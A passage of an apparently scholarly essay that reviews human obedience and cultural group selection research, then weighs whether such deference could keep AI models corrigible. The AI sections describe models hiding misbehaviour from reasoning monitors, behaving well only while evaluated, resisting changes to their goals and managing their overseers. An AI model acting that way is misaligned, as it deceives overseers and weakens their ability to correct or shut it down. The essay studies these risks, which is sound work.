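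Polish psychologists have since found higher obedience rates than Burger did, using a similarly shortened procedure. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. Another 40 people first spent time teaching the learner the material, and 31 of them pressed all ten, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier Polish experiment with 80 people also found a rate of 90%, according to PsyBlog's *The Most Controversial Psych Study Is Repeated*. But Grzyb and Dolinski left out the learner's final cry to be released, so their participants had less reason to stop than Burger's, and the higher rate is not evidence that people have become more obedient.

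### Obedience or belief in the cause?

Milgram thought that people under an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for their actions. In recorded interviews with 46 people who had continued to the end of his experiment, just under 60% said at least once that they had been following instructions, according to the British Psychological Society's account of work by Hollander and Turowetz. Orders may also change how people experience their own actions. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) reports that people acting under orders perceive a longer delay between their actions and the results, which psychologists treat as a sign of a weaker sense of control.

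The interviews are weaker evidence than they look. According to an analysis Lönnqvist describes, interviewers pressed participants until they explained their behaviour as obedience. Many participants also said afterwards that they had doubted anyone was seriously hurt, although those in the first experiment had rated the last shocks as extremely painful. When Milgram asked who was responsible for the learner's suffering, fully obedient people blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state theory, reply that people may have blamed themselves more in hindsight than at the time.

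The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants continued because they believed in the study's scientific purpose and identified with the experimenter, which they call engaged followership. In *Shock Treatment*, observers read descriptions of the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how far each would lead people to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where observers expected more identification with the experimenter. The experimenter's four replies also seem to support this view. The first three, which were requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, usually worked, but the only direct order, "you must go on", always led to refusal. Grzyb and Dolinski object that this last reply broke a promise, since participants had been told at the start that they could leave at any time.

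Haslam and Reicher also ran a mock prison for the BBC, assigning men to be guards or prisoners but giving the guards no direction. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* reports that the men did not simply accept their roles. They acted as a group only when they identified with it, and the prisoners used their solidarity to overturn the guards' authority. Identification can therefore produce resistance as well as obedience, depending on which group people feel they belong to.

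Direct tests of the theory have had mixed results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, told some participants they were helping neuroscience and others they were helping social science, on the assumption that neuroscience seems more like real science. In two studies, the neuroscience group completed more of an unpleasant task modelled on Milgram's, but a third study did not replicate the difference. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as readily when they thought they were in a commercial marketing test, which is hard to regard as a noble cause.

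*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of recordings of 136 of the original sessions. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. People who went to the end broke this procedure in 48% of cases, often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. Those who eventually refused broke it in 31% of cases before they stopped. Part of this gap may arise because violations became more common as the protests grew, and those who refused had usually left by then. Even so, people devoted to science should have tried harder to keep the memory test going. Those who went to the end were not thoroughly obedient either, since they pressed every switch but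 often neglected the other instructions, and the experimenter rarely corrected them.

A simpler explanation is that people found it hard to defy the experimenter to his face. Milgram noticed that they were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison of the versions of his experiment. An average of 55% of participants went to the end in versions where stopping required an open clash with the experimenter, compared with 11% in versions where it did not. The difficulty of defying him in person would also explain why so many stopped obeying when he left the room, although a weaker bond with him or his project would have the same effect.

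No single account explains all of Milgram's results, and people probably had different reasons for continuing. The experiments show that many people will do what a legitimate-looking authority asks while he is present, consistent and unopposed, but they provide little evidence of an internalized duty to obey that persists when he is gone. The traffic-light task is better evidence of such a duty, though only for a rule that harms no one.

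### How children learn pointless rules

Children follow arbitrary procedures long before they can judge whether these are useful. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, and included some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent, so that the useless steps were obvious, the chimpanzees tended to leave them out, but the children kept copying them, a behavior psychologists call overimitation. Two years later, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil found that children still copied such steps after learning to point out which actions were silly.

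Children also expect others to follow the procedure. In an experiment published in 2008 by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, an adult showed children a new game, and a puppet then played it differently. Three-year-olds often objected, and some told the puppet that it was not supposed to do that. The puppet's mistake harmed nobody, and no one had asked the children to enforce the rules. Ben Kenward found in 2012 that preschool children also protest when a puppet leaves out the useless steps of a task like the one with the box.

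Theories of norm psychology, an evolved disposition to learn, follow and enforce the norms of one's group, whatever they are, predict this behaviour. The experiments also support Simon's claim that docile learners accept useless lessons along with useful ones. But children may copy for simpler reasons, such as suspecting that an odd step has a hidden purpose or wanting to please the adult. Protest at a puppet's mistake is better evidence that children see a rule, although it shows only that they expect others to follow it, not that they would follow it themselves when tempted and alone.

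Later learning may turn such rules into habits. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *How we learn social norms*, propose that people first look for signs of a norm, then correct their guesses according to how others react, and finally internalize it. In their model, people may come to hold the norm as a moral value, as a record of what most others do, or as a default. Only the first counts as full internalization in the sense used here. The traffic-light experiments suggest that defaults matter too, since fewer people waited once they had thought about the money.

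### Rules set by an AI

If people respected a rule only because a human authority stood behind it, they should care less about a rule chosen by a machine. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested this with 977 Americans. Participants watched 20 ten-cent coins disappear, one each second, and could stop the loss at any time and keep the remaining coins. A rule told them to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which cost them $1.20. Half of them learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half that an ordinary user of the website where they were recruited had.

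In the study by Suri and colleagues, 64.3% of participants followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% followed the human's, although the researchers had expected the human's rule to have more force. Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow user, with average ratings of 3.9 and 5.7 on an 11-point scale. Those who felt closer to the rule-setter, whether ChatGPT or the human, expected more compliance from others and were more willing to comply themselves.

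The result suggests that people will follow a harmless rule with little regard for who made it. It is weaker evidence that they accept an AI as an authority. The researchers presented the rule to both groups, so participants may have been deferring to them and paid little attention to its source. ChatGPT also did not give reasons, answer objections or ask for anything that might trouble a person's conscience.

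### What small stakes and short sessions leave open

The traffic-light task took five to seven minutes, and following the rule cost a participant about 50 cents. Someone only slightly attached to rules might give up 50 cents to wait at the light but still evade a large tax bill or desert under fire. Experiments with such small sums therefore cannot distinguish slight internalization from strong, and they probably overstate how many people would make a serious sacrifice. The two rounds of the ball task were a month apart, which is long for this research but short compared with the years a citizen might take to discover that nobody enforces a law.

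Experiments within a single society can separate a person's motives for following a rule, but they cannot show how the disposition to follow rules arose. Simon's account of docility, which needs no competition between groups, and cultural group selection both predict that adults will follow a pointless rule. Ordinary learning within one lifetime could have the same result, because people whose parents and teachers mostly gave them sensible rules may follow a new one without asking what it is for. Researchers need to compare societies to tell these explanations apart. Compliance in the ball task already ranged from 44% to 61% between societies.

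## Evidence from societies and history

Competition between societies could act on differences in compliance like those in the ball task. The strength of its effect depends on how much compliance varies between societies relative to within them.

### How much groups differ

Population geneticists make this comparison with a statistic called F_ST, the share of all the variation in a population that lies between groups. It is 0 if the groups have the same make-up, and 1 if everyone within a group is alike and the groups have nothing in common. In the two-group example it was 0.36. Richerson and colleagues use it to state when a norm can spread despite harming those who follow it:

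group benefit / individual cost > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST

The group benefit is how much better a group does when everyone follows the norm than when nobody does. For the two-group example, this gives the same 20% threshold as before. At an F_ST of 0.1, the group must gain nine times what the individual loses, and at 0.01, 99 times.

Richerson and colleagues calculated F_ST from opinion surveys for 29 pairs or sets of groups. The values range from 0.008 to 0.612, with a median of 0.065.

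| Groups and subject | F_ST | Smallest ratio of benefit to cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saudis and Lebanese, on the role of clergy in politics | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Very liberal and very conservative Californians, on the environment | 0.277 | 2.6 |
| Shia and Sunni Muslims, on peace with Israel | 0.111 | 8 |
| Five Afghan ethnic groups, on the war and foreign forces | 0.065 | 14 |
| Muslims and Christians, on the role of clergy in politics | 0.063 | 15 |
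| Democrats and Republicans in Georgia, on AIDS spending in Africa | 0.008 | 124 |

Only six of the 29 values exceed 0.2. None of the questions concerns obedience in general, but the one about clergy concerns which authority people accept, and on that question the two countries differed far more than the two religions. For the ball task, the gap between the most and least compliant societies (61% and 44%) gives an F_ST of about 0.03 if the two societies are the same size. If following rules harms the individual, the habit would then have to benefit the group more than 30 times as much as it harms the individual for group selection to favor it. The true ratio may be lower, because a single decision in a game is a noisy measure of a person's habits, and noise inflates the variation within groups.

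Neighbouring groups differ much less in their genes than in their culture. Richerson and colleagues cite a comparison in which cultural F_ST, based on the World Values Survey, was about ten times genetic F_ST for neighbouring groups. If the cultural figure were 0.05 and the genetic one 0.005, the ratio of group advantage to individual disadvantage would have to exceed 19 for a custom to spread and 199 for a gene. Handley and Mathew found a similar tenfold difference among herding peoples in Kenya (*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, 2020). These comparisons support the claim that group selection has more cultural than genetic variation to act on, but they do not establish that the cultural variation is sufficient.

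Critics doubt that the statistic means the same thing for opinions as for genes. In comments published with the article by Richerson and colleagues, Agustin Fuentes and Marc Kissel object that a survey answer depends on language and context in a way that a gene does not. Ruth Mace and Antonio Silva add that attitudes to abortion, for example, tell us little about whether people cooperate. Richerson and colleagues reply that some of their questions concern sacrifices for the public good, such as taxes, and that context also complicates measuring genetic traits. They concede that they cannot be sure how far the answers reflect inherited culture rather than people's present surroundings, and that countries are seldom the groups on which selection mainly acts.

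A more damaging objection, from Ross and Atkinson (2016), is that if customs change gradually with distance, two faraway groups will look very different even though no boundary separates them. In their earlier study of 700 versions of a folktale from 31 European groups, about 9% of the variation lay between groups, but distance explained more of it (6.6%) than group boundaries did (3.7%). They also cite a study of nine indigenous peoples of Taiwan, in which the share of variation lying between groups was about a tenth as large for folk songs as for genes, although the cultural share is usually the larger one. Richerson and colleagues answer that a gradient is also a kind of group structure, and that F_ST can be calculated for any division of the population. That is true, but groups usually compete with their neighbours, and neighbours differ least on a gradient.

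F_ST is also a simple guide only when each person who follows a norm adds the same amount to the group's success. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* describes F_ST's central place in such additive models. The effect of deference may not be additive. An army in which nobody questions an order could do worse than one with a few sceptics, in which case more deference would not always make a group stronger.

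### How fast groups replace one another

Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated how fast cultural group selection works in New Guinea, where ethnographers had recorded many small wars. *The New Guinea Puzzle*, an essay on Peter Turchin's website, summarizes their 1995 results. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared in each generation, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans disappeared in 25 years. Typically, a clan lost a war and most of its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans.

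Even at these rates, change is slow. Suppose that groups with a helpful norm never die out, that 16.7% of the others do in each 25-year generation, and that all surviving groups are equally likely to take over the empty land. The norm then needs about 600 years to spread from a tenth of the groups to nine tenths. If it only halves the risk of extinction, it needs about 1,150 years. A norm that gave complete protection would take about 6,800 years at the lowest recorded extinction rate and about 300 at the highest. Soltis and his co-authors similarly concluded that a single trait that benefits groups would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

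These times may be too short. Turchin points out in his essay that clans in New Guinea often die out, but whole cultures rarely do. Neighbouring clans of one people share most of their customs, so the loss of one clan removes few customs from the region, and refugees can bring its distinctive ones to their new homes. Extinction could therefore explain differences that built up over millennia, but not a change within a century. Faster changes require people to copy other groups, move to them or obey a decree.

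War between peoples can spread customs further. In the nineteenth century the Nuer of southern Sudan expanded at the expense of the Dinka. Richerson and colleagues follow the anthropologist Raymond Kelly, who traced the Nuer's success to their system of marriage payments. It led them to count kinship through more generations, so they could call up more fighters, and they absorbed many of the Dinka they defeated. The case fits the theory of cultural group selection well, but the marriage custom had little to do with obeying leaders, and the Nuer had no rulers who could order them to fight.

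### Cooperation and punishment in the field

Turkana herders in Kenya also fight without officers. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd's 2011 study covered 88 of their raids on neighbouring peoples. Several hundred men took part in a typical raid, and most were neither relatives nor everyday companions. A man who stayed behind still benefited if the raid frightened off an enemy, without risking being shot. Some men did desert or hang back, and their communities punished them with beatings and fines. Richerson and colleagues describe the Turkana, at around a million people, as the largest society they know of without formal leadership institutions.

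Mathew and Boyd's study counters doubts that people in small-scale societies punish free riders at all. It also fits models in which punishment sustains sacrifices that individuals would otherwise gain by avoiding. But the raids are poor evidence of internalization because deserters could expect a beating. The warriors were also following a shared rule that their peers enforced, and nobody had to defer to a commander's judgement.

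Handley and Mathew tested a different prediction. If competition between cultural groups shaped norms of cooperation, people should be more willing to cooperate with those whose norms resemble their own. They questioned 759 people from nine clans of the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, and found that cultural similarity between groups predicted willingness to cooperate. But peoples who trade and intermarry for generations are likely to become similar, so cooperation may partly explain the similarity. People may also find it easier to trust those whose reactions they can predict.

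Comparisons within one place remove some of these alternatives. Richerson and colleagues describe a Tanzanian village where members of two ethnic groups divided money in an experimental game. The Sukuma, who have an elaborate system of village government, made some of the most generous offers recorded anywhere, while the Pimbwe, who have no such system, made low ones. Richerson and colleagues also cite an experiment in 16 societies that let people punish other members of their group. Cooperation rose in societies where people punished free riders, but stayed low where they also punished those who gave the most. Norms in the second kind of society look like a real case of the harmful customs that punishment can stabilize in the models. Richerson and Henrich (2012) review such experiments in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions* and conclude only that the data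 are "at least consistent with" cultural group selection.

Other field studies count against cultural group selection. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace ran similar experiments in up to 21 villages of one people in India, the Pahari Korwa. Behaviour varied widely between villages, and village size and the villagers' age and sex explained part of the variation. Studies that sample one village from each people could therefore mistake local circumstances for a shared culture. Villagers also showed little tendency to copy one another's contributions, and were less likely to copy the more generous ones. In Northern Ireland, Silva and Mace found that people more exposed to the conflict were less helpful to the other side, but no more helpful to their own.

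### Kinship, the Church and obedience

In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), Jonathan Schulz, Duman Bahrami-Rad, Jonathan Beauchamp and Joseph Henrich argue that the medieval Western Church unintentionally weakened obedience by forbidding cousin marriage and opposing polygamy, which gradually broke up the clans in which people owed obedience to their elders. For each population, they estimated how many centuries it had spent under the Church before 1500 and measured how tightly its traditional customs bound relatives together, through cousin marriage, shared households and descent groups. They then compared these figures with surveys and experiments on conformity, obedience, individualism and trust.

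"The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation" (Schulz et al., 2019) compares countries, regions within European countries, and the grown children of immigrants to Europe. In all three comparisons, a longer history under the Western Church went with less conformity and obedience, and with more fairness and trust towards strangers. Comparing regions within a country reduces the influence of national laws. The children of immigrants had grown up with the schools and courts of their new country, so differences that followed their parents' origins suggest that families pass on attitudes to obedience.

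However, the regions the Church held longest also had more towns, more trade and a different history of government, any of which could have changed attitudes to authority. Neighbouring regions also influence one another, so hundreds of regions provide fewer than hundreds of independent tests. The gradients that Ross and Atkinson found in folktales raise the same concern. Cultural group selection would also require societies with weaker clans to have outcompeted the rest, which Schulz and his co-authors did not test.

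Their study also measured obedience to impersonal rules, using the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York, who could ignore fines without consequences until late 2002. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel had counted more than 150,000 such tickets over five years. Kuwaiti diplomats left about 250 each unpaid, while Norwegian and Swedish diplomats left none. Diplomats from countries with weaker traditional kinship tended to leave fewer tickets unpaid, even though people in those countries place less value on obedience.

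Like the driver at the empty crossing, the diplomats who paid followed a rule that nobody enforced. Valuing obedience to elders and following such a rule thus seem to be separate dispositions, and one can decline while the other grows. But most of the offenders responded to enforcement rather than conscience. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98% when the city began to take away the number plates of diplomats who did not pay.

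### Bands that refuse to be led

Many foragers resist being ruled. This is evidence against the idea that a long history of group competition gave people a general readiness to obey leaders, which should be easy to see among foragers because their way of life is closest to that of early humans. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm reviewed accounts of 48 small societies in 1993 and found that their members worked together to stop anyone from dominating them. They mocked a man who acted superior, ignored his orders or moved away from him. If he persisted, they might expel or even kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers jointly dominate the would-be leader.

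These societies expect strict deference to the group's rules but very little to any person. The same people who ignore a bossy hunter may shame him for failing to share his meat. This fits a norm psychology that can stabilize defiance as readily as obedience, and it counts against the idea that people are naturally submissive to rulers. However, living foragers are an imperfect guide to the past. States and farmers have pushed many of them onto poor land, where nobody can accumulate much. Some foragers in richer places, such as the fishing peoples of North America's north-west coast, had chiefs and slaves.

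Resistance to leaders may also have grown out of deliberate agreement, without any selection between groups. Cofnas takes this view, and stresses that a forager who disliked his band's rules could rarely leave for a band with different ones. In support, he cites experiments by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues in which groups of eight drew on a shared resource. The two groups allowed to meet beforehand quickly agreed on a plan and on fines for breaking it, without first seeing less successful groups fail. Eight people in a laboratory can foresee the effects of a fine more easily than a whole society can foresee the effects of a constitution, but a band of thirty is closer in size to the laboratory group than to a whole society.

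### The falling value of obedience

In 1924 the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd asked mothers in Muncie, Indiana, to choose the three most important qualities for a child from a list. Of these mothers, 45% chose strict obedience and 50% chose loyalty to the church. When researchers repeated the question in 1978, 17% chose obedience and 22% chose loyalty to the church, while the share choosing independence had risen from 25% to 76%. In West Germany, the share of people who put obedience and deference first among the aims of upbringing fell from about a quarter in the early 1950s to about a tenth by the 1980s. If deference is stable once people have internalized it, these declines need an explanation.

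Deference to authority may have declined because people noticed that the disobedient did better. If so, one would expect parents to go on praising obedience while their children quietly gave it up. The surveys show parents openly preferring other qualities, which looks more like a change of norm. But self-interest could also have changed what parents valued. The sociologist Melvin Kohn found that fathers whose jobs let them use their own judgement valued self-direction in their children, while closely supervised workers put more weight on obedience. As jobs that allowed this freedom spread, teaching independence became a sensible way to prepare a child for work.

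People may also have kept the habit of deferring but changed which authorities they accept. A mother who no longer wanted strict obedience at home might still have expected her son to follow a doctor's instructions or stop at a red light. Burger's experiment fits this reading, since his participants obeyed the experimenter almost as often as Milgram's had more than four decades earlier. But one small experiment is weak evidence, and the fall in loyalty to the church could equally reflect a move to other authorities or a general distrust of authority.

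Obedience may also have declined because life became more secure, in which case it could return in a crisis. Michele Gelfand and colleagues compared 33 nations and found that those with a history of invasion, disease, natural disasters or crowding had stricter norms and punished deviance more. In their simulations, a temporary threat made norms stricter only until it passed.

The surveys cannot show how much each of these contributed, but most of the change probably came from how people raised their children. Richerson and Henrich suggest that children adopt local norms as ends in themselves because such norms usually last a lifetime and children know too little to work out the consequences of breaking them. Adults could then keep the attitudes they grew up with while their children learned different ones. Deference can last in each person and still fade from a society within three generations,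 which agrees with Gintis's result that an altruistic norm disappears when people stop teaching it.

### What comparisons can establish about cause

Data of this kind can rule out some claims. The foraging bands are hard to reconcile with a universal instinct to obey leaders, and the extinction rates are far too slow to account for Muncie. Showing that a habit of deference spread because it helped groups is much harder. In another comment on Richerson and colleagues, the psychologists Pat Barclay and Daniel Krupp argue that researchers must test each trait separately against rival explanations, show that the trait itself made the group succeed, and show that culture maintains the trait. A successful group may be full of obedient people only because obedience benefits each of them, just as a herd of deer may be fast only because speed benefits each deer.

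Peter Turchin and Thomas Currie describe a historical simulation in which cooperative traits spread only through competition between societies, and warfare with horses intensifies that competition. The simulation matched where large empires arose over 3,000 years, but the match was much worse when they disabled important parts of the model. Other theories might also fit this pattern, and Turchin and Currie call their results preliminary.

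A sharper test compares people on either side of an old border. The Kuba Kingdom in Central Africa, founded in the early seventeenth century, had courts, police, taxes and an army, while its neighbours lived in independent villages and chiefdoms. A 2017 study by Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn, James Robinson and Jonathan Weigel compared descendants of the two populations. Those whose ancestors had lived in the kingdom were more likely to break the rules of an experimental task and to cheat for money. Kuba parents also thought it less important to teach children to follow rules. The border was not random, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if strong states simply made people more obedient. Lowes and her colleagues suggest that where courts and police keep order, parents have less reason to teach children to follow rules out of conscience. Competition between societies may then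 favour effective enforcement and weaken internalized deference.

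## Arguments for and against extending the human case to AI

Human deference has lasted in some settings and faded in others, so it can support only a modest argument about AI:

1. Natural selection within groups, and people's own calculations, work against deference that leaves a person worse off.
2. Many people have nevertheless internalized some deference of this kind, and it has persisted.
3. Individual-level optimization therefore does not always remove costly deference.
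4. Later training puts similar pressure on an AI model that developers have taught to defer.
5. The mechanisms that protect deference in humans have counterparts in AI, or developers could create them.
6. Later training and competition therefore need not remove an AI's deference.

Step 1 applies to only some deference. In Simon's theory, docile people have more children than others even after accounting for the burden of their duties, so selection favours them. If human deference survived for that reason, it never faced the pressure described in step 1. That would still be useful to know, because developers might also be able to tie deference to abilities that training rewards.

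Step 2 needs qualifying. Only a minority of people in the traffic-light experiments followed the rule regardless of what others did, and mothers in Muncie came to value strict obedience much less. Humans have kept a capacity to internalize norms and a partial deference that each generation has to teach again.

Step 3 follows, but it refutes only the claim that optimization always destroys deference. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares make the weaker claim that the conflict between intelligence and corrigibility is severe and grows as AIs get smarter. The human case is evidence only about slow selection at one level of intelligence.

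Later training, like selection within a group, does favour whatever gets results for the single agent (step 4). But it penalizes deference directly only where deferring lowers the reward. If nobody interrupts a model while it trains on coding problems, its deference doesn't affect its reward. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this training still strengthens a general habit of getting around obstacles.

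Most of the argument's weight rests on step 5.

### Who plays the individual and who plays the group

| Mechanism in humans | Candidate in AI | Individual | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docility | Learning from human text and instructions | A model in training | The people who write the text and instructions |
| Conformity | Imitating common behaviour | A model in training, or one agent among many | The writers of the examples, or the other agents |
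| Punishment | Penalties in training | A model that breaks a rule | The developer and its graders |
| Competition between groups | Developers and customers keeping or dropping lineages | One copy of a model | The lineage |

Docility is the explanation of human deference that best fits AI. A language model learns grammar, facts and skills from the same writing that shows people taking advice and following instructions, so it can learn deference along with them. But docile people keep their duties only because telling duties from useful lessons takes too much effort. Reinforcement learning does much of this sorting automatically, because it strengthens whatever raised the reward and weakens whatever lowered it, so a model could lose the deference it learned from people while keeping the skills.

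Imitation protects deference less than conformist transmission would. A model trained only to predict text produces each behaviour about as often as people do in similar contexts. This corresponds to D = 0 in the conformity model, where a norm gains no extra advantage from being common.

A developer can penalize an AI model for every violation its graders detect, whereas human punishment relies on neighbours who would rather leave the job to someone else. But penalties can also teach a model to hide misbehaviour. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, cite an experiment in which researchers penalized models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

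Competition between lineages could favor deference more easily in AI than competition between groups does in humans, but only if deference benefits the lineage, which it may not. Copies of a model share the same weights, so almost all the variation in deference should lie between lineages. If that share (F_ST) were 0.99, deference could spread even if the lineage gained only about a hundredth of what each copy lost by deferring. In human populations, the group's gain usually has to be many times the individual's loss.

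### Deference that benefits outsiders

In a human village, the people who teach and enforce a norm also benefit from it. When an AI lets people correct it or shut it down, most of the benefit goes to people, who are not part of the AI's lineage.

In the two-group example, each group kept the gains from its own members' deference, and the overall share who defer rose from 50% to 51.7% in one generation. If the same total gain had gone to outsiders who spread it evenly over both groups, the share would have fallen to 47.9%, because the more deferential group would no longer have grown faster.

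Lo and Zhao (2026) model this problem in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Aligned AIs give up some of their resources to serve humans, while self-directed AIs use all of theirs to copy themselves. If humans become better off and support every lineage equally, self-directed lineages benefit without having given anything up. Natural selection favours alignment only if humans preferentially help the lineages that served them, for instance by restoring those first after a failure, and only while AIs still need that help.

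AIs' dependence on people and people's well-aimed rewards could both lapse. An AI that can restore itself depends less on people. Checking which AIs deserve support takes effort, and each person would rather leave it to others, which recreates the second-order free-rider problem among humans. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao respond that dependence is not enough without well-aimed rewards.

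People have sometimes deferred for the benefit of outsiders, but often under duress, as when the Spanish made Andean communities send men to the mines. Domestic animals are a more hopeful precedent. Dogs defer to people largely because people have long fed and bred the ones that did. Thorstad describes his dog dropping something it had picked up on a walk because he asked it to. He uses the example to distinguish what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone makes a request. An AI could likewise prefer to finish a task but stop when told to.

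Developers choose among AI lineages much as breeders choose among dogs, but an AI, unlike a dog, might be able to study the selection criteria and behave well only while it is being evaluated.

### Is trained deference brittle or self-correcting?

Cultural group selection takes centuries to spread one trait, whereas gradient training, the standard way to train AI models, can reshape behaviour within a single run. Gradient training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's score, and it can weaken whichever norms lower that score. Gintis thought that people, by contrast, could not drop only the norms that disadvantaged them. Developers can also use the speed of training to teach deference again whenever it weakens.

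Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such training instils corrigibility. Developers want corrigibility as a safeguard in untested situations, but they can only reward behaviour in situations they set up. A model may therefore learn what Yudkowsky and Soares call "brittle proxies", habits that look like corrigibility in training but diverge from it as the model becomes more capable. A model that has learned from human writing might also only be playing the part of a deferential assistant.

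Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with faulty goals would defend those goals. A person who objects to murder would refuse a pill that made them want to commit murder, even though they would enjoy murdering after taking it. Most AIs would have a similar reason to resist changes to their goals, including when the goals were wrong and developers most needed to change them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible would probably ruin one quality or both.

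The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Corrigibility* (2017). He imagines an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it accept correction. It turns off when the overseer presses the off switch because the overseer wants it to, so designers don't have to balance one incentive against another. The AI can predict that people dislike being lied to and want the off switch to work, even without a detailed understanding of them, and Christiano expects smarter systems to predict this better. He also thinks judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising such a plan.

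A corrigible AI would tend to correct its own faults. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, including any errors. A corrigible agent would want its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it misunderstood these, it would know that the overseer wanted the misunderstanding fixed. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, in which an AI that starts close enough becomes more corrigible over time. The threshold model of conformity is similar, since a group that starts above the threshold moves towards full compliance. But in that model other people pull a person back to the norm, whereas Christiano relies on the AI's own willingness to be corrected.

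Christiano concedes that an AI could start outside the basin or leave it. If it accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in values could make them adversaries. Learned corrigibility could also fail in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky worries that an AI might behave well while it is weaker than humans, then reinterpret the principle of corrigibility once it is more intelligent. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons rather than be a rule it could reconsider.

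The disagreement is mostly about what training teaches an AI to want. If an AI directly cares what its overseer wants now, Christiano's argument is strong. If it has some other goal that deference served during training, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it will have a reason to protect that goal. The human case gives Christiano some support, since intelligent people often defer without working out whether deferring serves their long-term aims. But few people would let an employer or a government rewrite their values, and corrigibility requires an AI to accept something close to that.

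Some researchers look for ways to reduce the conflict. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes an AI whose only aim is to preserve the power of the person in charge to correct it. Such an AI would draw cats when told to because ignoring an instruction would weaken that power. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that motives unlike ours are dangerous, but argues that they are less worrying in AIs of intermediate ability, because developers need not give AIs long-term goals that would be safe to pursue to extremes.

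Good intentions would not guarantee deference either. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that if an agent regards its goal as settled, people's power to overrule it is a standing risk to that goal. An agent devoted to human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but it could still try to manage the few people who hold that power. The incentive weakens if the agent expects oversight to correct its mistakes. Simon's docile learners are in that position because they gain from teachers who know more than they do. An AI that came to know more than its overseers would gain less from their corrections.

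### Approval and unequal power

Christiano's argument depends on the AI caring what its overseer wants. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, attributes such concern in people to "Approval Reward". This proposed part of the brain's reward system makes other people's approval feel good. Imagined approval feels good too, so people take pride in following norms even when they are alone. Approval Reward also makes people fairly relaxed about their values changing, as long as people they admire would approve of the change.

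Byrnes argues that ordinary rewards would not have this effect. If an engineer secretly rewarded a robot whenever he noticed it following a rule, the robot would come to want him to notice, and would have no reason to follow the rule when he wasn't watching. He expects AIs that learn mainly by reinforcement to lack Approval Reward unless programmers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models show some of the same behaviour because they imitate people, and Byrnes takes no position on whether that behaviour would last as the models became more powerful. Today's leading models learn from human text and then from reinforcement on tasks, so his argument alone cannot show which influence will prevail.

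Approval may also work best among people of roughly equal power. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers whether people are honest partly because they can always imagine getting caught. A far more capable AI might be certain that nobody would catch it, and it could then stop being honest. Milgram's experiments make this worry plausible, since most participants stopped obeying once the experimenter had left the room. However, Byrnes points out that some people try to live up to a cartoon character, who can't catch them at anything. He concludes that such motives can survive great differences in power, but only if designers set them up correctly. An AI that simply craved one person's approval might learn to seem honest, which he thinks is easier to learn than being honest.

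*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares corrigibility to a constitutional limit, because the more capable party accepts that others can narrow or revoke its mandate. Human rulers who accept such limits still need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who are about as capable as the rulers and can refuse to cooperate. A very advanced AI might not need anyone's cooperation.

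Human deference is also partial, and societies cope with that because their members differ. Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake. The traffic-light experiments suggest less attachment to rules, though many who ignored a pointless rule may respect rules that matter. When some people break a rule that matters, others can report or resist them. People also withdraw deference from whole institutions without society collapsing, as many did from the church in Muncie. Copies of one AI model share weights, so if one copy stops deferring in a given situation, the others probably will too. Developers therefore need AI deference to be more dependable than human deference has usually been.

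### Socialization or a social contract

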